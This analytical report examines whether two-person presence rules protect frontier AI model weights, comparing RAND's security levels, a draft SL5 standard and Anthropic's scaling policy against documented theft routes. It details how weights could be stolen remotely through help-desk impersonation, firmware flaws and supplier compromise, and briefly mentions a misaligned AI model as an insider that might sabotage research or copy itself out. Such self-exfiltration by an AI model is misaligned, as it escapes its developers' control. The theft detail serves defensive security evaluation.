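# Do Two-Person Physical Presence Rules Protect Frontier AI Model Weights?

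## Model weights, the people who might steal them, and two kinds of two-person control

A two-person presence rule forbids anyone, however trusted, from being alone with protected equipment. Militaries have long used such rules for nuclear weapons and the keys to secret communications. Several recent proposals would extend them to data centers that hold frontier AI models (the most capable of their time), to prevent any technician, engineer or guard from stealing a model's weights alone. How well the rule protects weights depends on what they are, where copies are stored and who would want to steal them.

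### What weights are, and why one copy is enough

A trained AI model consists of an architecture, which is the structure of the calculation, and weights, which are the billions or trillions of numbers that fill that structure. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, identified the weights as the asset to guard because nearly everything expensive about a model goes into them: the computing power, the data and the developer's own improvements to the training method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, none of which someone who copies the weights has to pay.

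Developers of closed models rarely publish file sizes, but openly released models give a fair idea. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored at about four bits each. At four bits each, all the parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes. The download is larger, at 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), presumably because the format also needs scaling factors and some parts of the model use more bits. At sixteen bits per parameter, a common precision in training, the same model would take up 5.6 terabytes.

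A file of that size is awkward to steal, though far from impossible. Nobody can memorize it or pass it on in conversation, which is one reason *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), classes weights as unusually defensible compared with algorithms or ideas. A monitoring system may also detect a transfer of terabytes. Yet 1.56 terabytes fits on a single solid-state drive small enough for a shirt pocket, and a ten-gigabit network link running at full speed could transfer it in about 21 minutes.

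RAND named only two things a thief needs besides the weights file: computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. In 2024 it put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights anyway. The open release of Kimi K3 gives a rough check on whether a thief would need anything else. When the weights came out in July 2026, Willison counted seven providers already offering the model through a single marketplace. Those companies had Moonshot's documentation, so a thief with only the files would probably take longer, but would not need the developer's cooperation.

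The developer also loses its means of controlling the stolen copy, which nobody can reliably take back. A company that serves a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model, but none of these measures work on a copy running on someone else's machines. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that the new holder can also remove the safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to decline dangerous requests.

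### Where the copies are

RAND considered five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use, public access through a customer interface, and "on-premises" deployment, where a separate organization runs the model. The weights can be on different machines in each environment, and often in different buildings.

During training, the current weights sit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialized chips that do the calculation. The cluster also periodically saves a copy of the model's state, called a checkpoint, to storage so that a crash does not lose weeks of work. A late checkpoint is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. The finished weights go to storage servers, and other machines load them from there. Researchers also load them to fine-tune the model or study its internals. In May 2025 Thiergart reported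 that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected laboratories to pull them back into data centers. Backups add more copies, which must be kept in a separate place to be useful.

Serving users creates the most copies of the weights. Each accelerator needs its share of the weights in its own memory to answer requests, and a popular model needs many groups of accelerators, each holding a complete copy. A current server with eight top-end accelerators has roughly two terabytes of this memory, enough to hold all of Kimi K3. A developer that used 8,000 accelerators to serve a model of that size could have up to 1,000 complete copies running at once.

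Unlike the copies on drives, these live copies disappear when the power goes off, because accelerator memory loses its contents. A thief therefore cannot pull out a chip and read it at home. But encryption on the storage servers does not protect a model in use. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest level of protection, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) ask for tamper protection around compute cores and accelerator memory because data there is unencrypted during computation.

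Many of the machines do not belong to the developer. Cloud companies and data-center operators own or house them, and their staff swap parts, run cables and hold keys to the building. These staff count as insiders, just as the developer's own engineers do. An insider here means anyone with legitimate access who misuses it or is forced to misuse it.

So "weight storage", RAND's heading for many of its measures, seldom means one room. RAND advises centralizing all copies on a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems. It calls this a prerequisite for many other forms of security, and warns that a thief can steal the weights from a forgotten, less secure copy even if the rest of the system is secure. Full centralization is hard to achieve, however. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each weight enclave (the isolated part of a network where machines with direct access to the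 weights run) to a single facility, but even they allow for several enclaves. A presence rule protects only the copies in the rooms where it applies, so an evaluator needs an inventory of the copies to judge how much the rule protects.

### A rule about bodies and a rule about commands

Security staff use "two-person" for two different controls, and much confusion about protecting weights comes from running them together.

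A two-person presence rule governs who is physically in a room, and a room under such a rule is called a no-lone zone. The official American definition, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *no-lone zone (NLZ)*, is a space that, when staffed, must hold at least two appropriately cleared people "who remain within sight of each other". An empty, locked data center hall therefore complies, but two technicians in neighboring aisles with a row of tall server racks between them break the rule because they can't see each other.

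When a drive fails in a storage server, a technician has to go in, open the machine and replace the drive. Under a presence rule, a second cleared person goes in too and checks that the technician puts the old drive in a sealed container for destruction instead of stealing it. There is no command for anyone to approve, because the server detects the new drive and rebuilds its data automatically.

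Multi-party authorization applies to commands on a system. If an engineer asks to copy a model's weights to a second cluster, the system holds the request until another authorized person approves it from a separate account. The two people can be in different cities, and neither has to go near a server. Some organizations require a quorum instead of a pair, such as any three of seven key holders. Thiergart and colleagues allow either an approval workflow or cryptographic split knowledge, in which each person holds part of a secret and no single part is enough to use it.

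Each control misses some thefts that the other can catch. The approval system can't stop someone from pulling a drive out of a server. A second person in the server hall can't detect a copy command that arrives over the network, because the machine's lights blink the same way whether it is serving customers or sending the weights abroad. Approval also binds only people who go through the software that requires it, so an attacker who has taken over the underlying machine may never submit a request.

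NIST uses the term "two-person control" in two senses. One is continuous surveillance and control of material by at least two authorized people, each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures. This is a physical rule, and it is stricter than a no-lone zone because the second person must also understand the task. But NIST's catalog of security controls, in a passage that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, also gives "two-person control" as another name for dual authorization, which is approval of commands. A company that promises two-person control over its weights could therefore mean either. Thiergart and colleagues put dual authorization under access control and two-person integrity under physical protection, and anyone who audits a company's promise should make the same distinction.

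### RAND's scales of attack and defense

The value of either control depends on the attacker, since no security measure works against everyone. RAND's 2024 report sorted attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should withstand it. The figures below are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

| Attacking operation | Rough scale | Matching defense |
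|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1: likely thwarts amateurs |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2: likely thwarts most such efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | SL3: likely thwarts syndicates and insiders |
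| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | SL4: likely thwarts most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus state infrastructure built over decades | SL5: could plausibly thwart most such operations |

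The categories describe operations rather than actors. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable states can each carry out more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. The same intelligence service might therefore use an OC4 operation against one laboratory and an OC5 operation against another.

OC3 matters more than the other categories for a presence rule. It oddly combines a criminal gang with no access to the organization and a disgruntled employee who may have a great deal. RAND grouped them because robust defense against either takes a comparable investment, though it concedes that the specific measures only partly overlap. SL2, one step down, leaves insiders out of its threat model, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

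Insiders can also operate above OC3. RAND's list of ways to reach the weights includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the target company, and a foreign service that recruits an employee in one of these ways can supply its own planning, money and tools. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model as a distinct form of insider threat, one that has no body to watch but might try to sabotage research or copy itself out.

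For each security level, RAND drew up a benchmark, a list of minimum measures that builds on the levels below it. RAND offered these lists as a starting point for security teams and explicitly not as a compliance standard. They are based largely on interviews with experts, who broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A label such as "SL4" is best read as a statement of which attackers a system is meant to stop, and judging whether it would stop them involves a fair amount of expert guesswork.

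Later work has nonetheless adopted the scales. Thiergart and colleagues took the term SL5 from RAND for their draft of March 2026, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* made the top level the goal of a policy proposal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept all five operational capacities unchanged and extended the security levels to the techniques behind the models. To avoid confusion, it relabeled the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, with W for weights.

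An operation at OC3 or above can do much of its work remotely. An attacker may steal an engineer's credentials, exploit a flaw in the software that serves the model, or slip hostile code into a supplier's update, and then work on the machines from another continent while two honest people are in the room with the machines. What does a rule about who may be in the room add against such attacks?

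## What the proposals require and what laboratories already do

RAND's benchmarks require several people to approve digital actions starting at SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders, but they ban working alone with the machines only at SL5. Two-person rules also differ in what they require. Some call for two people to open a door, others for two people to stay in the room, and one for somebody to witness every action.

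### RAND puts approval first and company last

RAND's two lowest security levels, SL1 and SL2, require little more than an ordinary cloud provider offers. SL2 calls for guarded data centers that admit only authorized people, and RAND counts any standard cloud provider's data center as meeting that requirement. SL3 and higher levels require more.

| Level | Getting to the machines | Approving actions on the system | Working alone inside |
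|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints on every path from public space; frequent sweeps for intruders, for example hourly | Two people approve each update to sensitive code; several people approve each full copy of the weights | No rule against it |
| SL4 | Guards and digital systems on every route, so that neither one person nor a pair can get in without further approval | As at SL3, plus a delay (at least 24 hours, for example) before changes to the code that handles the weights take effect | No rule against it |
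| SL5 | Several armed guards and digital security systems at all times | As at SL4, plus approval by several people before any information leaves the isolated network | Forbidden, even for authorized staff |

For digital access at SL3, RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass the two approvers through a "force submit" feature, direct access to the files or a flaw in the approval software. It requires new approval each time someone copies the full weights, for example to set up a new data center, and one approver must be a key executive such as the chief information security officer. It allows at most 20 people to make copies, 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code against the weights through an interface that restricts the output.

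SL3's physical security measures protect against outsiders much more than insiders. The hourly sweeps are meant to find intruders, and a monthly search is meant to find unauthorized devices. A technician with a valid badge can pass both checkpoints and then work alone. One SL3 option lets an engineer work freely with the raw weights in a disconnected room. For that option, RAND relies on keeping storage devices from entering or leaving the room and does not call for a second person.

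This gap is odd because attackers at this level include disgruntled employees. RAND partly covers it with other measures. It requires stored weights to be encrypted from SL2 upward, so a stolen drive should be unreadable without the keys. At SL3 it adds background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or sensitive systems. Weights in use have no comparable protection until SL4, where RAND asks for confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted in memory.

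RAND's SL4 measure controls entry to the protected machines but does not require two people to be present, although its wording is easy to misread that way. Under the measure, "no single individual or pair of individuals" should be able to reach the machines without further approval or validation. This is stricter than a presence rule in one respect, because two colluding colleagues could satisfy a presence rule by arriving together, but at SL4 they would still need approval or validation from someone or something else. Once the guards have admitted a person, however, nothing in the measure prevents that person from being alone.

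Other SL4 measures limit what a person could do alone. RAND would ban phones, laptops and USB sticks inside or near the protected machines, and require both a paper and a digital log of everyone who enters. It would also bar third parties from the protected area. Taken literally, that would exclude a cloud company's repair staff, though RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4's requirements for isolated storage anyway.

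RAND introduces the rule that nobody may "interact with the system alone without other trusted authorized personnel" only at SL5, probably because of where people work at each level. At SL3, authorized researchers use the weights through software interfaces, often from another building, so a companion in the server hall would watch technicians and hardly anyone else. At SL5, RAND allows outside connections to the isolated network only for production-critical uses and has people do everything else locally and in person, so a presence rule covers most of the people who handle raw weights. Concern about slowing work down may also have played a part, since the experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures that would do so.

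The benchmarks allow a company to adopt the rule earlier. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024 partly because some of its components did not exist, such as sealed devices that can run a model but never release its weights. A company can supervise access without new technology if it has enough trusted staff to fill the shifts.

### The SL5 Task Force draft

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues expands RAND's single sentence into a more detailed plan. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 is not binding and focuses on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, hardware and a vetted workforce.

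The draft distinguishes Red Zones, where people and machines may handle protected information, from Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. It models Red Zones on an American intelligence directive on rooms for highly sensitive government secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, normally without windows, with sensors at the entry points and motion detectors inside. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that prevents a stranger from following an authorized person in.

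Inside a Red Zone, two authorized individuals "must be present at all times". Only people cleared to SenL-5, the highest of five vetting tiers, may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one tier below, needs a continuous SenL-5 escort, and the site must log all their activities.

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues attached this rule to an existing NIST control and added the requirement for a second person. The NIST control restricts unescorted access to people with a suitable clearance, authorization or need, but a person who qualifies may be alone.

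The rule also applies well outside the server hall. Any system with network access to protected information has to sit in a Red Zone, and the draft allows for offices on the same network, in San Francisco for example. A researcher working late in such an office could not be alone at a terminal. Anyone working in a Red Zone also needs an escort unless they are vetted to SenL-5, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as the tier for custodians of the weights. A laboratory would therefore have to vet a large share of its researchers as custodians or assign a great many escorts.

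That vetting is heavy by corporate standards. Candidates fill in a disclosure form modeled on the US government's security clearance questionnaire, and the employer conducts verified interviews with them and their references. It screens them again every 13 months and intensively monitors their use of the most sensitive systems. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is still "inherently limited", and that laboratories may need the government's help against the most capable states. They give this weakness as a reason for dual authorization of commands. It also supports the presence rule, because a foreign intelligence service would have to recruit two employees instead of one.

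The draft lets each organization decide which digital commands need two approvals, but emphasizes those involving protected models or their encryption keys. For operations on the weights, at least one approver must be a SenL-5 custodian. NIST's commentary on the underlying control suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people do not always approve each other's requests.

An auditor would need two points in the presence rule clarified. First, "at all times", read literally, would require two people in a sealed hall even when there is no work to do, whereas NIST's definition of a no-lone zone applies only when somebody is there. Second, it is unclear whether one SenL-5 holder escorting a vendor's technician counts as two authorized individuals, or whether the visit needs a second SenL-5 holder. If one is enough, the only witness to a corrupt escort's actions would be an unvetted visitor.

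### Official manuals and general standards

The Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, covers no-lone zones in *Servers And Network Devices* (2025), the server-room rules in the government's security manual. The rules concern government computer systems in general rather than AI. They describe the aim of a no-lone zone as two-person integrity, "where all actions are witnessed by at least one other person". This is stricter than NIST's within-sight rule, which two people could satisfy even if one spent the whole visit looking at a phone.

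The GCSB does not, however, require any agency to have a no-lone zone. Agencies that operate one must put up suitable signs and secure the entrances and exits. Every agency must keep its servers in secured cabinets, control the keys and write a security plan for each server room.

The Secure Controls Framework, a general catalog of more than 1,500 security and privacy controls, includes a weaker version in *Dual Authorization for Physical Access* (2026). Under this "two-person rule," two authorized people with separate cards, keys or PINs must act together to get into a highly sensitive area, such as a safe or a high-security cage. The rule covers only entry, so a company could satisfy it with two badge readers and then let one of the two people leave.

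An evaluator can learn even less from more familiar certificates about who may be alone with the weights. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed widely used standards, including several from NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and concluded that none was designed to secure AI training. It found, for example, that they do not sufficiently cover access to training checkpoints. Laboratories and data-center operators therefore either treat an AI cluster as an ordinary data center or improvise their own controls. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to an established set of NIST controls, as Thiergart and colleagues did in their draft.

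### What Anthropic says it does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its protections for weights in enough detail to compare them with these proposals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied stronger safeguards to more capable models through AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic designed ASL-3 security mainly against sophisticated attackers without state backing, and it doesn't cover many of the insiders whom RAND's similarly named but separate SL3 is supposed to stop.

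A log of policy changes by Anthropic (2026) includes the controls that the company planned in October 2024 for ASL-3. Anthropic planned to remove standing, high-privilege access to the weights by requiring code review and authorization by several people. Employees would instead get temporary access, and only after using a hardware authentication device, giving a justification and obtaining approval. For physical security, the company planned searches for hidden surveillance equipment, regular sweeps for intruders and simulated break-ins. Like RAND's SL3, the list includes close control over commands and measures against outsiders in the building, but no rule that two people must be present.

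Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had determined whether the model needed that level of protection. It reported more than 100 security controls, including "two-party authorization for model weight access" and a preliminary egress limit, which caps how much data can leave the protected machines.

Two-party authorization is a digital control, so it does not restrict what a technician may do alone in the server hall. Anthropic's public descriptions of its security do not mention a two-person presence rule. Some of its data centers may still have one, since the company deliberately withholds sensitive security details, but outsiders have no basis for assuming that they do.

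On May 14, 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed what ASL-3 was meant to achieve. ASL-3 had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". An amended footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. ASL-3 still covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights. "Sophisticated" insiders have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access.

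The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition does not depend on skill. A technician who can get permission to spend an hour at a server appears to meet it, as do most of the other people a presence rule is meant to keep under observation. ASL-3 therefore offered no assurance against the thefts that such a rule is best suited to prevent, although Anthropic said it would keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders.

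### Are data-center partners insiders?

The amended policy soon led to a dispute over who counts as an insider. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was not keeping its security commitments. Version 2.2 named corporate espionage teams among the attackers that ASL-3 should withstand. Yet Amazon, Google and Microsoft run data centers where Anthropic's models operate, and all three have reasons to want a competitor's weights. Habryka wrote that an espionage team at one of these companies would have "virtually unlimited physical access" to the machines if a senior executive backed it. He estimated only about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would consider such an attempt worth the risk within a year, but argued that the policy had promised protection anyway.

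Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections covered all of the company's deployments, including those in the cloud, and that it had made no exceptions for partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said instead that the scenario was outside the policy's scope because the May 2025 change had excluded sophisticated insiders. He counted people who work for Anthropic's partners as potential insiders, and cited the definition used by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, as support for a similar reading.

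Habryka objected that everyone consulted outside Anthropic had taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people. Habryka estimated that the broader reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded category, whereas readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. Habryka answered that the policy defined insiders by access to *systems that process* the weights, and that a data-center executive can walk up to those systems. Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy used the other wording.

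Habryka is more convincing about the policy's wording. A policy that is meant to protect against corporate espionage but excludes anyone who can get near the servers needs to specify which rule applies to a partner's staff. Karnofsky's defense of the underlying choice is stronger. Given what models could do at the time, he was mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and he thought keeping out most opportunistic attackers was enough. He also said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

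Whether a partner's technicians count as insiders affects how a presence rule should be designed. If they are insiders with access, ASL-3 did not cover what one of them might do alone. If they are outsiders, Anthropic had promised to protect the weights from people who control the building. In that case, a second technician employed by the partner would offer little protection against an order from the partner's management, so the second person would have to report to Anthropic.

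### The policy since 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic says that separate documents cover legal requirements that differ from it.

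Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go further. It expects developers to need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that can automate AI research. For the latter, it also asks for a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use the models to do catastrophic harm, and it extends the necessary controls to contractors and the chief executive. Companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights, so Habryka's scenario would not need to be considered if the partners joined one.

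RAND's ban on working alone starts at SL5, one level above SL4, so a developer could follow these recommendations fully without adopting a presence rule. Thiergart and colleagues set a higher standard for the same kind of model. They name a laboratory close to fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5, arguing that states would have strong incentives to steal or sabotage such a system. Their position fits RAND's scales better, because a model that could speed up all further AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority state operation, which SL4 is not meant to stop.

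Anthropic's plans for that stage include ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. The company also intends to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for concerning behavior by human or AI insiders. These logs would help with thefts committed through Anthropic's systems, but if a technician pulled a drive out of a server, they might record it only as a hardware fault.

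## Which routes to the weights pass through a guarded room

A presence rule can interfere with a theft only if someone enters the room to carry it out. An attacker who can work over a network has little reason to risk meeting a guard, so few thefts may involve entering the room. This reasoning fits most thefts on record, but it is less certain for the thefts that worry laboratories most, where attackers would have to get past much better network defenses than ordinary companies have.

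### RAND's 38 routes

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that introduced the security levels, lists 38 routes by which somebody might steal weights. It found that the great majority had been used in real attacks on computer systems.

RAND grouped the routes by technique and did not record where the attacker has to be, so the "presence" column below is an inference from its descriptions. The last two columns give the highest feasibility score of any route in the category, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for OC3 (crime syndicates and insiders) and OC4 (standard state operations).

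| Category, with examples | Routes | Presence at the weights | Top score, OC3 | Top score, OC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code: exploiting software flaws | 4 | Never needed | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials: tricking staff, guessing passwords | 4 | Never needed | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control: breaking or backdooring login and encryption systems | 4 | Never needed | 2 | 3 |
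| Bypassing the main security system: misconfigured storage, forgotten copies | 3 | Sometimes needed | 3 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks: flaws in machine learning software, malicious prompts | 5 | Never needed | 4 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks: wiretaps, reaching isolated networks | 3 | Sometimes needed | 2 | 4 |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Needed for most routes | 4 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks: tampered equipment, code or services | 3 | Sometimes needed | 4 | 5 |
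| Human intelligence: bribery, extortion, planted job candidates | 5 | Sometimes needed | 4 | 4 |

The 17 routes in four of the categories don't require anyone to go near the machines. The AI-specific category includes two ways of copying a model by querying it, without stealing a file.

Another 14 routes are in categories where the details determine whether anyone has to be physically present. A bribed employee could be a technician with a screwdriver or an administrator working from home. A forgotten copy of the weights could be on an open storage server or a discarded drive. Reaching an isolated network usually requires someone to carry something in, but that person may be innocent. RAND cites the security company ESET, which counted 17 malware families that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. If an employee unknowingly brings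 in an infected drive, the second person would see a colleague doing routine work.

Only seven of the 38 routes (18 percent) are physical, but that share doesn't predict how many thefts would be physical. RAND divided the routes to help organizations plan their defenses. It counts the exploitation of software flaws as four routes, depending on whether the vendor knows about the flaw, whether a fix exists and how many flaws the attacker has. Someone else could reasonably count it as one. The list also counts a military takeover of a data center and a phishing email as one route each, although criminals send phishing emails by the million. Attackers usually combine routes, so a theft might begin with a bribe, continue with a planted device and end with a transfer over the internet.

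A presence rule covers only some of the routes on the list. RAND warns that, in most cases, vulnerability to a single route can compromise an organization's security. For example, a laboratory could close all seven physical routes and still have its weights stolen through a help desk.

### How feasible the physical routes are

RAND's scores are more informative than the count. They run from 1 to 5 and represent the chance that a single operation succeeds, in bands of 20 percentage points, so a 1 means at most 20 percent and a 5 means more than 80 percent. These estimates account for whether the attacker would accept the costs and risks. The table below pairs RAND's scores with an assessment of what a second authorized person could do about each route.

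| Physical route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | What a second person could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Watch a technician, cleaner or visitor who would otherwise be alone |
| Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | See somebody plug one in inside the room, but not drop one in the parking lot |
| Access to devices in other places, such as laptops | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Nothing |
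| Evading electronic locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Notice a stranger, if anybody is there at the time |
| Penetrating protected hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Interrupt work done on site, but not work on a stolen device |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Raise the alarm, at best |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Nothing |

The score of 3 for direct access at OC3 means that a capable gang or an insider has roughly even odds of getting at a sensitive machine in person. RAND includes people with a legitimate reason to be there, such as maintenance and cleaning staff, even if their work has nothing to do with the sensitive system. A presence rule would put these people under observation.

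Remote routes still look easier than sending somebody into the server hall. At OC3, RAND gives a 5 both to social engineering, which means manipulating staff into helping, and to using one compromised account to gain control of others. At OC4, direct access stays at 3, while attacking a supplier and exploiting an unknown software flaw both rise to 5.

Planting portable devices scores highest of the physical routes at OC3, and the attacker may never enter the building. RAND's example is Agent.btz, malware that infected the US Department of Defense in 2008 from a USB device found in the parking lot of a base in the Middle East. The attacker relied on an honest employee to take the device inside. Configuring computers to reject unapproved devices would do more to prevent this than requiring a second person to be present.

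A presence rule also offers little protection against an intruder who defeats the locks at night. The rule allows the hall to be empty, and then nobody is there to notice a stranger. Guards, alarms and motion sensors have to detect the intruder.

The scores are hard to apply to a frontier laboratory for two reasons. First, RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 security, the weakest level, and counted any real step toward the weights as a success. If a laboratory greatly improved its network security but left its server halls alone, the physical routes would become relatively more attractive, but this wouldn't appear in the table. Second, the experts disagreed much more about physical, supply-chain and human routes than about ordinary hacking, so the 3 for direct access is a rough midpoint of varied opinions, while the high scores for stolen credentials are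 closer to a consensus.

### A stolen administrator credential

An attacker could phone a laboratory's help desk, pretend to be an administrator who has lost a phone, and persuade the staff to reset the password and second login factor. Criminals do this regularly. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report on intrusions investigated by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, describes a long-running group that impersonates employees to help desks in this way.

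The attacker then logs in as the administrator, looks for accounts with wider access and finds the weights. If no other control stops the attacker, the storage servers send the file just as they would to a new serving cluster. Nobody in the server hall would see anything unusual. The only employee who deals directly with the attacker is on the phone at the help desk, possibly in another city.

Attackers sometimes steal credentials from an employee's home computer. In the LastPass breach, which RAND describes, they got into an employee's personal computer through a media program flaw that the vendor had patched more than two years earlier. They installed a keylogger to record what the employee typed, then used the employee's password to reach sensitive material at the company.

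A presence rule would matter here only if the credential worked solely from inside a no-lone zone. A thief with only the password would then need to enter the building or take over a machine already inside. The Red Zones proposed by Thiergart and colleagues would have much the same effect.

### A flaw in server-management firmware

Most data-center servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely restart the server, reinstall its software or view its screen. The controller runs its own firmware and works even when the main processor is off. An attacker who reaches the network connecting these controllers and finds a flaw in their firmware can take over a server from below the operating system, where ordinary security software has trouble detecting the intrusion. RAND notes that a breach of the hardware maker Gigabyte revealed firmware vulnerabilities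 affecting millions of data-center servers.

At most, a person standing nearby might see the server restart. In a hall with thousands of machines, that would hardly be suspicious.

An attacker can also alter firmware in other ways, and how much a second person helps depends on which one they use. If the hostile firmware is already in the server when it leaves the factory or warehouse, two honest technicians will install it without either seeing the other do anything wrong. Intelligence agencies have used this kind of access. In Operation Rubicon, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption in its products. This gave them access to secrets from dozens of countries over many decades, and a two-person rule in the customers' cipher rooms would not have prevented it.

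Altering firmware by hand, by contrast, requires somebody to connect a device to the server or replace a component, and a companion can see that happen. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, is an example of hand-delivered code, though its target was industrial control equipment rather than a server's firmware. RAND cites a Yahoo News report that the operation used several front companies to get a mechanic into the plant at Natanz. The mechanic allegedly plugged a USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's machine. A companion could have seen this, although it may have looked like part of the mechanic's job.

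After any of these changes, the altered machine can send the data over the network weeks later. A second person can catch the attack only during the few minutes when someone installs the change, and has no chance to catch it if the change is made remotely or arrives with delivered equipment. An evaluator should therefore ask anyone who claims that a presence rule protects against firmware attacks how the attacker would install the firmware.

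### A compromised supplier

AI developers run a lot of code they did not write. Many laboratories use PyTorch to train models, and in December 2022 attackers replaced a component of a prerelease version with a malicious package. According to RAND, the package extracted sensitive data from the systems that installed it.

A similar package on a training cluster could be far more damaging. The cluster downloads an update from a trusted source, and the hostile code runs with the permissions of the training job, which must be able to read the weights. If the cluster can also reach the internet, the code can send the weights out. Every step is automatic, so a second person in the hall would have no chance to intervene.

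The same method has worked against better-defended organizations. The compromise of SolarWinds, a software supplier, affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and the US government's cybersecurity agency. AI companies depend on products from several of these firms.

A second person can help only when the supplier sends someone on site, such as an engineer to repair a cooling unit next to the racks. Even then, attackers may prefer to use the supplier's network connection. The thieves who took financial data on 110 million customers of the retailer Target first broke into the network of its heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used the contractor's access to enter Target's network.

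### What breach statistics can tell an evaluator

Data on ordinary breaches support the same conclusion. RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 breaches reported in the United States, almost 12 percent of which involved a physical element. It cautions that the collection's definition of "physical" may differ from its own.

Many of those cases probably involved missing laptops rather than intruders in data centers. According to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, lost or stolen devices such as laptops and thumb drives caused 45 percent of breaches two decades ago. Encryption and cloud storage have since made a missing laptop less damaging, so the older cases may also overstate how common physical breaches are now.

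Recent breaches have mostly been digital. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, 31 percent of breaches began with a software vulnerability. Credential abuse accounted for another 13 percent, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that software flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the 19-year history of Verizon's report.

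Mandiant found a similar pattern in the intrusions it investigated in 2025 and could trace to a starting point:

| How the intruder first got in | Share of intrusions |
|---|---|
| Software exploit | 32% |
| Voice phishing | 11% |
| Access gained earlier by another attacker | 10% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% |
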